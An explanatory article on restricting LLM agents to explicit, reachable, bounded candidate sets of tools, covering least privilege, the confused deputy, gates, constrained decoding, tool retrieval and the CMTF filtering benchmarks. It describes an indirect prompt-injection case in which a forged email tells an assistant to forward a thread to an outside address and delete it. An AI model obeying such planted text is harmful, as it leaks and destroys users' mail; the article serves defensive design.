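# Limiting what LLM agents can do with explicit, reachable and bounded sets of candidate actions

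## What an LLM agent can do, and what a candidate set is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent combines such a model with tools, which are ordinary software functions that, for example, search a mailbox, edit a file, send a message or move money. The model chooses the tool and its inputs, so a bad choice has effects outside the conversation, whether the model made a mistake or someone manipulated it.

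Developers can respond by training and instructing the model to choose better, and by restricting the actions it can choose from. To restrict them, software works out a finite list of permitted actions, called a candidate set, before each step. The list depends on what has happened so far and what the user has allowed, and the agent must pick from it. Much of the thinking behind candidate sets is older than LLMs. Operating-system designers were arguing in the 1970s about how much authority a program should have, and researchers in automated planning have long described an action by what must be true beforehand and what it changes.

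### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The runtime, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's task, the session history and a description of each available tool. A description normally gives the tool's name, a sentence or two about its purpose, and a schema that lists its arguments and their types. The model then generates text. When that text contains a tool call, the runtime intercepts it, runs the function and returns the result to the model. *When2Call* (2025) describes this set-up as typical. The result joins the context, which is all the text the model receives on its next turn, and the model either writes another call or answers the user. The loop ends when the task is complete, something fails, or the agent reaches a step limit.

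*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) formalizes a single turn. Given the user's query and the available tools, the model chooses a tool τ and generates a call c, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments. The tool returns a payload z = τ(c), and the model generates its answer from the query, the call and the payload.

An LLM cannot execute code itself. It relies on the surrounding program to parse its output and run the requested function, as *RocketSmith* (2026) explains for an agent that designs rockets. Every effect the agent has on the world therefore passes through ordinary code, so developers can restrict the agent by writing that code to reject certain actions.

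A tool's result comes back as text in the same context as the user's instructions. The runtime can label it as tool output, but the model may still treat a sentence in a retrieved email as an instruction rather than as information.

### Actions, states and candidate sets

Suppose an email agent has six tools: `search_emails`, `read_email`, `summarize_email`, `send_email`, `forward_email` and `delete_email`. A user asks it to summarize Dana's email about the budget. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) use a similar agent to argue for restricting tools, because the request requires searching, reading and summarizing, but not sending or deleting.

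The tool library T has six members here. The state s_t is the set of facts available to the agent at step t, such as the sender's name or a message's identifier. The candidate set V_t ⊆ T contains the tools the agent may choose from at that step, and the agent chooses an action a_t ∈ V_t. After the tool runs, the state becomes s_{t+1} = s_t ∪ E, where E is the set of facts the tool produced. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) sets out this notation for a method of filtering tools, and counts a task as complete when the state contains every fact the goal requires.

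For the summary, the agent starts with a mail folder and a sender's name. A strict filter would give it V_0 = {`search_emails`}. The search produces a message identifier, so V_1 = {`read_email`}, and once the agent has the text, V_2 = {`summarize_email`}. A looser filter might keep all three tools in the set throughout. Under either filter, `send_email`, `forward_email` and `delete_email` belong to T but never enter V_t.

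An action a_t is a whole tool call, with the tool's name and its arguments, while V_t as Babu and Iyer define it contains tools. Their filter decides which tools to offer and leaves the arguments to the model, so a_t ∈ V_t means only that the call names a tool in the set. A system can also list complete actions, such as "read message 417", that leave the model no arguments to fill in. The action space, all the actions that the agent could take in principle, contains every tool with every possible combination of arguments, so a single entry in T such as `send_email` covers every possible message to every address.

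A useful candidate set should be explicit, reachable and bounded, and each of these words asks for something separate.

A candidate set is explicit if it is written down before the model chooses. A line in the prompt such as "be careful with deletions" does not qualify, because nobody could say in advance which calls it rules out. A blocklist is written down, but it lists what the agent may not do and leaves everything else open. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends the opposite policy, called fail-safe defaults, in which access is denied unless it has been permitted. If a developer forgets to put a tool on an allowlist, the agent fails at some task and a user complains, but if she forgets to put one on a blocklist, she may find out only after the agent has used it.

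Reachable means possible from the current state, in one of two senses. An action is reachable now if the state already contains the tool's required inputs, or R ⊆ s_t, where R is the set of facts that the tool needs. Babu and Iyer call such a tool executable. An action is reachable later if some permitted sequence of earlier actions would supply the missing inputs. At the start of the summary task, `delete_email` is not reachable now because the agent has no message identifier, but it is reachable later because a search would supply one. A candidate set for a single step needs only the actions that are reachable now, but working out what the agent could ever do also requires following the sequences. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same point about people. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could read a file, one must check whether he has access, whether he can change the rule that governs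 access, and whether he can change who may change that rule.

An action can qualify in either sense without being helpful. Babu and Iyer distinguish relevant tools, whose descriptions resemble the request, from executable tools, and distinguish both from tools on a route to the goal. For a request to summarize email, `delete_email` is relevant and becomes executable after one search, but calling it doesn't help produce the summary.

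A candidate set is bounded if it is finite and restricted by permissions. Any list of tools is finite, but a set whose only member is "run a shell command" limits almost nothing, because the argument can be any command. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a software-security foundation's list of the main risks in LLM applications, uses the same example and recommends that an application that only needs to write to a file get a tool for that instead of a shell. Permissions narrow the set further. A permission is a rule that allows a given user or agent a given action, often only with certain arguments, such as sending mail only to colleagues.

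### What can go wrong with a request for a summary

Suppose that someone forged Dana's email, or added a paragraph to it, to include instructions for any assistant that reads it to forward the thread to an outside address and then delete the thread. The agent runs `read_email`, the instructions enter the context, and the model's next output is a call to `forward_email`. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads to redirect what it does. Security researchers call this variety indirect because the attacker leaves text for the agent to find instead of talking to it. OWASP describes a very similar case, in which a personal assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarize incoming mail. A malicious message leads it to search the inbox for sensitive information and send what it finds to the attacker.

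The attack needs a model that follows the planted text and a tool that can carry it out. Most defensive effort goes into the model. Iyer and Babu argue that as long as `send_email` and `forward_email` are available while the agent reads a stranger's message, the only defence is the model's refusal. If the agent doesn't have those tools during the task, it cannot forward anything, even if the model follows the planted text. Removing the tools seems right when the task is to summarise the message, but it helps less when the user wants a reply, because the agent then needs a sending tool at some point.

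Removing the tools applies the principle of least privilege, also from Saltzer and Schroeder, that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. OWASP divides an agent's excess power into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. In the mailbox example, correcting any one of these would have stopped the theft. The developer can reduce functionality by installing an extension that only reads mail. She can reduce permissions by logging in to the mail service with a read-only session, so that the service rejects any attempt to send. Or she can reduce autonomy by requiring the user to review each draft and press "send" himself.

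A developer chooses most of these measures once, when building the agent, but a candidate set can change from step to step. Iyer and Babu treat a tool's presence in V_t as temporary authority, which the agent holds only while the state justifies it. For example, an agent that may have to send a message at step nine does not need to be able to send one while it reads a stranger's email at step two.

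The other old idea is the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators gave the company's compiler permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file for writing because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, and the billing information was lost.

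According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the operators who installed it, and had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. He also pointed out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. An agent that summarizes email can become unsafe in the same way when somebody connects a tool that sends email, even if its model and prompt stay the same.

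Iyer and Babu call LLM agents confused deputies by construction. The parallel holds in the most important respect, because the writer of the malicious email has no access to the mailbox but can steer an agent that does. Hardy's remedy was more fine-grained than a shorter list of tools. He wanted programs to hold capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove their holder's right to a particular object. The compiler would have used one ticket for the statistics file and another, supplied by the user, for the debugging output. The user had no ticket for the billing file and so could not have supplied one. A candidate set of tools temporarily withdraws one of the two authorities rather than keeping them separate. When the agent does need to send an email, the problem returns in the call's arguments, since the agent may choose the recipient on the user's instructions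 or on those of the malicious email's writer.

### The menu, the tokens and the calls

The mathematical definition of a candidate set does not by itself stop an attacker. To have any effect, the set must constrain at least one of three things in the agent's loop: the menu shown to the model, the tokens the model can generate, or the calls the runtime will execute.

The menu is the easiest to change. The runtime leaves some tool descriptions out of the prompt, and the remaining tools are the visible set. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) describes a proxy that does this for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents discover and call tools. When an agent asks for the list of tools, the proxy returns only those that match the agent's role. A shorter menu also saves space in the prompt and leaves the agent fewer wrong tools to choose from.

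A model can still call a tool that has been hidden from it, because it generates text and can write a name that is not in the visible set. The name may be common in its training data, it may remain in the session's history from an earlier step when the tool was offered, or the malicious email may contain it. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) classifies faulty calls and has a separate category for those where the tool exists and the arguments are valid, but the tool was not in the visible set at that step. If the runtime executes every call that nothing explicitly rejects, it will execute these too. The visible set then influences what the model calls without limiting it, and the true candidate set is all of T.

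A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as an action, so the action space at every step is the model's whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3. This use of "action" is different from a tool call. At the token level, a developer can impose a candidate set through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that cannot lead to an allowed output. If the allowed outputs include no call to `forward_email`, the model cannot finish writing one. The method requires control over how the model generates text. Iyer notes that many runtimes lack this control because they describe the tools in the prompt, let the model write freely and then parse the output.

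The last place is the call itself, where a gate, meaning code outside the model, examines each proposed call and runs it or refuses it. Uppala's proxy makes a second check here because a manipulated or mistaken model may name a tool that the proxy never listed. To enforce a candidate set, the gate has to test membership in V_t rather than in T. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes an engine that tests membership in T by looking up each tool name in the registry of tools and returning an error if the name is unknown. This lookup would catch an invented `wipe_mailbox` but let `forward_email` through, because that tool is registered even though it is not in V_t.

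Iyer and Babu state that their protection depends on this condition. They assume that the serving layer treats V_t as the complete set of callable tools, so an agent can't bypass it by using a remembered tool name or a malformed call. The gate can also be in a downstream system. For example, if the session is read-only, the mail server rejects attempts to send mail even if the agent's own software has a bug. OWASP recommends putting authorization in such downstream systems rather than leaving it to an LLM.

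A gate that checks only the tool's name does not restrict the arguments. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which deals with agents that disclose private information through their tool calls, points out that tool availability and schema validity determine whether the agent can form a call, but not whether particular data may go to a particular destination. If the user asks the agent to reply to Dana, `send_email` has to be in V_t. Messages to Dana and to the attacker are then both calls to a permitted tool with arguments of the right type.

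## Listing the candidate actions in advance

In some tasks, the environment supplies the list of actions. The rules of chess determine the legal moves in every position (twenty at the start of a game), and a program can compute them exactly. Text-adventure games accept typed commands such as "open mailbox", but most of what a player could type has no effect. Jericho, a 2019 research interface to these games, finds the commands that have an effect by trying possibilities in the game and checking whether its state changes. ALFWorld presents simulated household chores as text and at each step gives the agent a list of admissible commands, such as taking a mug from a particular shelf.

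Jericho can test commands by trying them because it can save the game and restore it afterwards, but testing `delete_email` this way in a mailbox means deleting an email. An admissible action can also be a bad one, such as a legal chess move that gives away the queen.

When the environment doesn't provide a list of actions, a developer can write one that fixes both the tools and the objects they act on. *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (Limniatis, Schaarmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that arranges a given set of terms into a hierarchy by calling editing tools. The finished hierarchy must contain each given term exactly once and no other terms. Compared with methods that prompt a model to write the hierarchy as text, the agent produced the best structure in most tests, but it used far more tokens and time. The tools were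 only partly responsible for the result, because the agent's memory of its earlier edits and a set of organizing rules that it could revise also helped.

The model can also propose its own candidates. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft several actions, combines and rewrites the drafts, and has GPT-4o rank the results for safety and effectiveness. The list exists before the final choice, but only GPT-4o's ranking keeps dangerous actions off it.

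### Choosing from the list

The simplest way for the model to choose is by number. The runtime stores the candidate calls and prints them as a numbered menu. If the model writes "3", the runtime executes the third call. The model never writes the call itself, so it cannot misspell a tool's name or change an argument, and the runtime can reject any number that is not on the menu.

Many runtimes let the model write the call instead. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark for agents with large sets of tools, the prompt contains descriptions of the tools and instructions to reply with a tool name and arguments in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The model can then write arguments that nobody could list in advance, such as the text of an email. But the runtime needs a gate or constrained decoding to keep the model to the list. A constrained decoder can store the allowed strings in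 a tree called a trie and follow it token by token.

A model can also score every candidate as a whole. The best-known example is SayCan, a Google robot system that Ahn and colleagues described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). The robot has a fixed library of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". For each skill the system multiplies two numbers:

score = p(description | instruction) × p(success | current state)

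The language model gives the probability that it would write a skill's description as the next step. A separately trained model estimates the chance that the robot would succeed at the skill from where it is. The two numbers are multiplied to score the skill. Suppose a user has spilled a drink and the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.3 and "go to the sponge" 0.2. If the sponge is in another room, the chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. The scores are then 0.03 and 0.18, so the robot goes to the sponge first. It adds that step to the text and scores the skills again, repeating this until "done" scores highest.

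SayCan's estimate of feasibility lowers the score of an impossible skill without removing it, so a skill that the language model strongly favours can still win. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, apply a strict rule before any scoring. Their system controls a team of robot arms that move objects around a shared workspace. An arm's full action space consists of staying still, plus every pair of an object and a place to put it. The rule keeps a pair only if the arm can reach both the object and the place, and only if the place is the object's final destination or a shared hand-over point closer to it. The arm's LLM then scores each remaining action a by

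(1/|a|) Σₖ log p(aₖ | context)

where aₖ is the k-th token of the action's description and |a| is the number of tokens. Dividing by |a| matters because multiplying probabilities penalizes long descriptions. A two-token description with probability 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.25, while a four-token description with 0.6 per token has only 0.13, even though the model finds each of its tokens more likely. The average ranks the longer one higher.

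As Yang and colleagues point out, an arm that chooses this way cannot produce an illegal action. That guarantee depends on a correct rule and accurate information about where things are. In simulation, the teams succeeded about as often as teams that negotiated in ordinary language, with less than a seventieth of the communication, but this result concerns coordination between arms and doesn't show whether scoring works better than free generation. Scoring also requires the developer to have access to the model's token probabilities, and each extra candidate adds computation.

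### From tools to complete actions

A list of tools needs only one entry, `share_file`, to let an assistant share files, but a list of complete actions needs an entry for every combination of arguments. Sharing one of 50 files with one of 20 contacts at one of three access levels gives 50 × 20 × 3 = 3,000 candidates. If the tool accepts any group of contacts, the 2²⁰ − 1 possible groups bring the total to more than 157 million. If the user can also attach a message, the list becomes too long to write out.

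One way to shorten the menus is to ask for the arguments one at a time. The agent picks a file, then a contact, then an access level, and sees 73 entries across three menus. This makes the choice manageable but adds no safety, because all 3,000 actions remain possible.

Narrower tools remove candidate actions. If the developer replaces `share_file` with `share_read_only`, the agent no longer chooses an access level, and 1,000 candidates remain. If the new tool works only within a four-member project, 200 remain. Typed arguments also help by limiting the values an argument can take. For example, an access level can be one of three words instead of any string. Anthropic's *Tool reference*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes a `strict` option that guarantees that tool names and inputs match the declared schema.

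Requiring references to existing objects can keep the attacker's address out of `forward_email`, which types cannot do. If the tool accepts only the identifier of an entry in the user's address book, the agent cannot use it to forward an email to a stranger. The protection fails if the attacker is already a contact. It also fails if the agent has a tool for adding contacts, because forwarding to a stranger is still reachable once the agent adds the stranger to the address book.

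In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) combine all of these remedies in a system that turns chemistry papers into database records. An LLM-driven program generates tools from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and the relations allowed between them. The agent can create or change records only through these tools. Each one checks its inputs against the ontology and describes any violation so that the agent can correct the call. Other generated tools link a chemical's name in a paper to its identifier in the existing database, so that an abbreviation and a full name lead to the same entry. Code of this kind can test whether a call is permitted without listing every permitted call.

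### The action-selector pattern

A developer can go further and stop the model from reading what its actions return. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this the action-selector pattern. The model translates the user's request into one or more predefined tool calls and never sees the results. The paper compares this to a "switch" statement, which picks one branch of a program from a fixed set. Its example is a customer-service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the settings for changing a password or payment details. The actions can also be templates, such as a database query with blanks for the model to fill in.

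The pattern protects against instructions planted in anything the tools retrieve, because the model that chooses the actions never reads what they return. If a user says "show me Dana's email", the assistant puts the email on the user's screen without passing the text to the model, so the text cannot influence what the model chooses. A fixed list of actions would not be enough by itself, because an attacker could steer a model that read the email towards any action on the list. The protection would also lapse if the runtime added the displayed email to the conversation history, since the model would then read it on the next turn.

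The user's own message still reaches the model, and it may contain malicious text, either because the user pasted it in by accident or because the user is the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing the user's prompt from the context before the agent composes its reply, so that malicious text in the prompt can't affect the reply. Such text can still lead the model to choose the wrong action from the list or fill in a template with the wrong value.

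In exchange, the agent can no longer act on what it finds. It cannot carry out the request "reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting", because it would have to read the email to know what to look up. Another example is an assistant that organizes files according to their contents. With full access to a shell, it could attempt any such task, but a malicious file could make it run arbitrary code. Restricting it to predefined commands makes it immune to such files, but the developer then has to do most of the work in advance, and the assistant can no longer search by meaning, which was the reason for using an LLM.

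### Shortlists from large libraries

An agent connected to several services can have hundreds of tools, too many to describe in every prompt. A retriever shortens the list by comparing the request with each tool's description. It often converts both into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts have similar meanings. It then keeps the tools whose vectors are closest to the request's.

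Gan and Sun (2025) built *RAG-MCP*, a retriever for MCP servers, each of which can bundle several related tools. It ranks the servers by similarity to the request, can send the top ones a trial query to check that they respond properly, and puts only the best match in the prompt. On web-search tasks with a Qwen model from early 2025, this picked the right server in 43.13% of trials, compared with 18.20% when keyword matching shortened the list and 13.62% when the model saw every server. The method still failed in more than half of the trials, and the model could not recover from a bad match because the prompt contained no other server.

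According to *MCP-Zero* (2025), a later system for finding tools, *RAG-MCP* returns every tool from the server it selects. This is convenient but works against least privilege. If the retriever selects a mail server so that the agent can read Dana's email, the agent gets `forward_email` as well as `read_email`.

Retrievers that select individual tools can do much better. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), a shortlist of three tools from a library of 121 had a hit rate of 97.1%. The retriever in *Toolshed* (2024) was 95–100% accurate on smaller libraries, but 80–100% accurate when the library had more than 500 tools and the shortlist had fewer than six. In the same paper, an agent called tools with 97–100% accuracy on one dataset whether it had one tool or 128, which is a reason not to shorten lists by default.

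According to *Tool search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a Claude feature, tool selection degrades sooner, at 30–50 tools. The difference is probably due in part to the kind of tools, since tools with clearly distinct purposes are easy to tell apart in any number. With Anthropic's feature, the model does the searching. The developer sends every tool definition and can mark up to 10,000 of them for loading on demand. Claude starts with a search tool and perhaps a few common ones. When it needs another, it writes a search pattern or a plain-language query and receives up to five matches by default. Anthropic estimates that this typically reduces the tokens used for tool definitions by over 85%. With fewer than about ten tools, loading everything at the start is usually faster, according to Anthropic's *tool search* guide for agent developers.

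This feature shortens the visible set but leaves the candidate set unchanged. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, because Claude keeps access to the full library and uses tokens only for the tools it needs. The security risk is that an instruction in Dana's email could lead Claude to search for a forwarding tool, which the search would find. Strict mode does not prevent this, because Anthropic builds the grammar, the rules that constrain Claude's tool calls, from the full list of tools, including those Claude has not yet loaded. A retriever also relies on tool descriptions that somebody else may have written, possibly with bad intentions.

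### How long the list should be

A longer list is more likely to include the right tool, but it also gives the model more wrong ones to confuse it with. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) study both effects in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* They start from coverage, the share of requests for which the right tool is on the list, and argue that it should be corrected for chance. If only one tool in a library of N is right, a random list of K tools includes it with probability K/N. In a library of 370 tools, that is about 2% for a list of seven, 13.5% for a list of 50, and 100% for a list of all 370, which involves no selection.

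Their measure is called bits over random:

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

Here P_obs is the coverage that the retriever achieved and P_rand is the coverage of a random list of the same length. Each bit represents a doubling of coverage relative to chance, and a score of zero means the retriever did no better than chance. The correction for chance matters more when several tools are suitable. If four of the 58 tools in a library are suitable, a random list of 20 contains at least one of them about 83% of the time. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), which introduced the measure, uses a library of this size to show that even a perfect selector may score only about 0.02 bits.

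Repantis and colleagues then trained a small program to set the length of the list separately for each request. A retriever ranks the tools, and the program goes down the ranking, deciding after each tool whether to stop. If the right tool is on the list when it stops, the program receives a reward of −log₂(P_rand), where P_rand is the chance that a random list of the same length would contain the right tool. Otherwise it receives nothing. With 500 tools, the reward for a successful list is about 7 bits if it has three tools and about 2 if it has 100, so the program learns to keep lists short when it can.

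On 370 functions from a standard tool-calling benchmark, ranked by keyword, the program covered 90.3% of requests with an average of 7.4 tools, while a fixed list needed 50 tools to cover 90.8%. Corrected for chance, the program scored roughly 5.5 bits and the fixed list 2.7. With the same functions ranked by meaning, a fixed list of five did better, covering 97.5% of requests, while the program stopped after 1.4 tools on average and covered 85.0%. On ToolBench, a larger collection, a fixed list of five covered 64.7% of requests and the program 61.9%. But the fixed list missed every tool ranked sixth or lower, while the program found 16.7% of those ranked from sixth to twentieth.

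In a test of whether shorter lists also help a model choose, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received lists of tools for 120 requests and had to pick exactly one tool each time. The program that makes the lists, retrained for this test, produced shorter ones than before.

| List | Right tool is on the list | Claude picks it when it is there | Claude picks it, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
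| Variable length, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Five tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Here too, short lists score higher in the middle column partly because they are easier to guess from. If the list contains the right tool, a model picking at random would be right 20% of the time with five tools and 100% of the time with one. The percentages in that column also cover different requests, because the variable lists left out the right tool mostly on harder ones. In the last column, which avoids both problems, five tools lead by 1.6 points, or about two requests in 120.

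The trade-off is clearer in the 23 requests for which the right tool ranked second to fifth. When a variable list contained the right tool, Claude picked it 76.8% of the time, compared with 60.9% for lists of five, which always contained it. But the variable lists contained the right tool for only 62.3% of these requests, so Claude succeeded with them only about 48% of the time overall. Fewer distractors do seem to help Claude choose, but in this experiment the benefit was too small to make up for the missing tools.

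### Stopping, asking and choosing nothing

Claude had to pick a tool, so every failure in that experiment was a call to the wrong one. With lists of five tools, the right tool was missing for 15.8% of requests, and Claude chose one of the others. In those cases, an agent connected to real accounts would have done something that nobody had asked for.

If Claude had been able to decline, and had done so exactly when the right tool was missing, wrong calls would have fallen to about 11% of requests with lists of five and about 5% with the variable lists. The shorter lists would then have been the better choice where a wrong call does more harm than no call. This is the best case, since in practice a model would also decline some requests it could have handled.

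A list of candidate actions needs entries for not acting. Without an entry for stopping, an agent that has already delivered a summary has to keep calling tools until it reaches its step limit. The agent also needs to be able to ask which Dana the user means when the address book contains two, and to choose none of the tools when the user wants a calendar event moved and the list contains only mail tools. An agent that writes freely can usually reply in words instead of calling a tool, but one that chooses by number or by score cannot, because some candidate always has the highest score, even if all of them are poor. For this reason, SayCan includes "done", and Yang and colleagues always allow their robot arms to stay still.

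The list can also be empty. When a search with Anthropic's feature matches nothing, it returns an empty result instead of an error, and Claude decides what to do next. Babu and Iyer's filter returns no tools when it finds no route to the goal. Their benchmark counts this as a failure, but they suggest that a deployed system could ask the user for clarification or fall back on ordinary retrieval. Wan and colleagues take the strictest approach and halt the agent if every candidate violates the safety constraints.

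In a scoring system, the wording of entries such as "do nothing" can affect how often the agent chooses them. Because the model compares strings, a short, common phrase may score higher or lower than a long, specific action for reasons unrelated to the task. A developer can avoid part of this problem by having the agent ask the user when no action reaches a minimum score.

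## Computing which tools are reachable and authorized at each step

For the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM", a retriever will probably return `search_events`, `update_event`, `create_event` and `delete_event` together, because all four concern calendars. It doesn't account for the order of the steps, in which the agent must find an event before updating it. To account for that order, software needs a tool contract, a machine-readable statement of what a tool requires before it runs and what it produces.

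### Tool contracts

Contracts of this kind come from automated planning. In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a program that planned the actions of Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS described each action by its preconditions and by the facts it adds and deletes. For Shakey to push a box from A to B, for example, the robot and the box must both be at A. The push deletes the facts that they are at A and adds the facts that they are at B. Given a starting state and a goal, the program searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, with each action's preconditions holding by the time the robot got to it. Planning researchers later adopted PDDL, which appeared in 1998, as a common language for such descriptions.

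Babu and Iyer write the contract of a tool t as

t = (d, R, E, c, ρ)

where d is the tool's description, R is the set of facts it requires, E is the set of facts it produces, c is an optional cost and ρ is an optional risk label. The contracts for five calendar tools might contain the following.

| Tool | Requires (R) | Produces (E) |
|---|---|---|
| `search_events` | `date`, `event_description` | `event_id` |
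| `create_event` | `date`, `event_description` | `event_created` |
| `read_event` | `event_id` | `event_details` |
| `update_event` | `event_id`, `new_time` | `event_updated` |
| `delete_event` | `event_id` | `event_deleted` |

An ordinary schema lists `event_id` as an argument of `update_event`. The contracts also specify that `search_events` produces this identifier. With contracts, the permitted order of steps follows from the tools and the goal, so a developer doesn't have to write it by hand in a workflow graph.

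Unlike STRIPS, these contracts don't include deletions, so the state only gains facts. After `delete_event` runs, `event_id` is still in the state and `update_event` still counts as executable, although the event is gone. This rarely matters in a task of two or three steps, but it matters more for approvals because a user may want to withdraw them.

All five tools are relevant to the dentist request. At the start the state is {`date`, `event_description`, `new_time`}, so only `search_events` and `create_event` are executable. Of those two, only `search_events` is goal-directed, meaning that it lies on a path to the goal {`event_updated`}. A path from state s to goal g is a sequence of tools t₁, …, tₖ in which every tool's requirements are available when its turn comes:

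R(tⱼ) ⊆ s ∪ E(t₁) ∪ … ∪ E(tⱼ₋₁) for every j, and g ⊆ s ∪ E(t₁) ∪ … ∪ E(tₖ).

The result depends heavily on how the facts are named. If the goal were "there is an appointment at 4 PM" instead of `event_updated`, `create_event` might reach it in one step, and the user would end up with two dentist appointments.

### Causal Minimal Tool Filtering

Babu and Iyer call their method Causal Minimal Tool Filtering (CMTF). "Causal" here means only that a tool's effects help turn the current state into the goal. At each step, the filter finds a shortest path to the goal and offers the model only the first tool on it.

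The filter finds the path by breadth-first search, which examines every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. For the dentist appointment, running `search_events` would add `event_id` to the state, and running `create_event` would add `event_created`. Neither new state contains `event_updated`, so the search continues from both. In the state with `event_id`, the filter can try `read_event`, `update_event` and `delete_event`, and `update_event` adds `event_updated`. The search has already ruled out every one-step path, so `search_events` → `update_event` is a shortest path, and V₀ = {`search_events`}.

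The model then writes the arguments and the runtime makes the call. Once `event_id` is in the state, the filter searches again from there and returns V₁ = {`update_event`}. After the update, the state contains the goal and the filter returns no tools. If two shortest paths begin with different tools, the filter can offer both, although Babu and Iyer's tests break ties by a fixed rule and always offer only one tool. With n possible facts there are 2ⁿ possible states, so the search could become slow in a large system, but the tasks in their benchmark take only about three steps.

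The benchmark has a library of 100 invented tools and 102 tasks, 34 each for calendars, email and files. Some tools are distractors, such as near-duplicates of the right tool, or tools for sending and deleting. Four models attempted every task with each of six methods for choosing the visible tools, for a total of 2,448 runs. At each step, a model received the request, the current state and the visible tools, and had to pick exactly one tool. It had six steps to reach the goal.

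| Tools shown | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tools per step | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 100.00 | 24,569 |
| Top five by keyword | 0.61 | 2.36 | 5.00 | 4,407 |
| Top ten by keyword | 0.72 | 1.93 | 10.00 | 5,039 |
| All executable tools | 0.65 | 1.98 | 5.73 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on one shortest path | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.90 | 2,555 |
| CMTF | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2,405 |

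Showing only the executable tools worked worse than showing every tool. One likely reason is that a model asked to move an appointment, and shown `create_event` but not `update_event`, calls the closest available tool. When the full list includes `update_event`, the model can look for the identifier that tool needs. Showing every tool on the shortest path worked as well as showing only the first, so nearly all of the benefit comes from computing the path, and hiding the later steps adds very little to success.

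### What the filter adds for strong models

The average gain came from two of the four models. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 0.48 with all tools to 0.94 with CMTF, which accounts for almost three-quarters of the total gain, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro Preview went from 0.83 to 1.00. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite, already completed every task with all 100 tools visible.

For Sonnet 4, CMTF couldn't improve success, but it removed a few wrong calls and cut the tokens per task from 24,858 to 1,819. Loading tools on demand also saves tokens and doesn't require contracts. The cost saving may be smaller in practice than the token saving, because model providers often charge less for a prompt that begins the same way as the previous one, and a tool list that changes at every step breaks that repetition.

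*ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) is a larger test of seven models with libraries of 25, 100 and 250 tools. The models completed 85.7% of the main tasks with CMTF and 32.1% with the full library. But the results for individual models are strange. Under CMTF, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite completed every task, while the generally stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.2% and made 1.17 wrong calls per task. A confusing menu can't explain those failures, because the list had only one tool on it. Perhaps the model named tools that weren't on the list, or the test software misread its output.

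The same benchmark has a condition named "full causal path", which completed only 24.0% of tasks, against 99% for the condition with that name in the earlier paper. The two papers define the condition differently, so the gap is not a failure to replicate. In the earlier paper, it showed the tools on a single shortest path, fewer than two per step. In *ToolMenuBench*, it showed the tools on any valid path, about 26 per step, and the results were the same as for showing every executable tool.

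In both benchmarks, the filter also receives the goal as a set of facts, but users write sentences, which a person or program has to translate into facts. Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, tested what happens when software guesses the goal. "Take care of this email" could mean summarizing the email, drafting a reply, sending one or archiving the message, and each meaning leads to a different path. Across seven models and 120 tasks, CMTF succeeded 99.5% of the time when it had the correct goal and 80.1% when it used the most likely guess. In 19.4% of the runs that used the guess, the agent carried out a valid plan for something the user hadn't asked for.

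The strongest model in that test, Claude Opus 4.8, did worse with the filter. It completed 97.5% of the tasks with all 32 tools visible and 88.3% when CMTF worked from the most likely goal. A model left with one tool has to follow the interpretation of the request that the filter started from, rather than interpreting the request itself as it could with every tool visible.

Babu and Shukla address the problem by asking the user a question when no goal is likely enough, or when the two most likely goals are too close in likelihood. They treat the question as another tool, whose contract turns `ambiguous_goal` into `goal_specified`. This raised average success to 97.0% and cut wrong-goal runs to 2.5%, but it also led to a needless question on 16.8% of the clear requests. With the question tool, Opus completed all 120 tasks, three more than with no filter.

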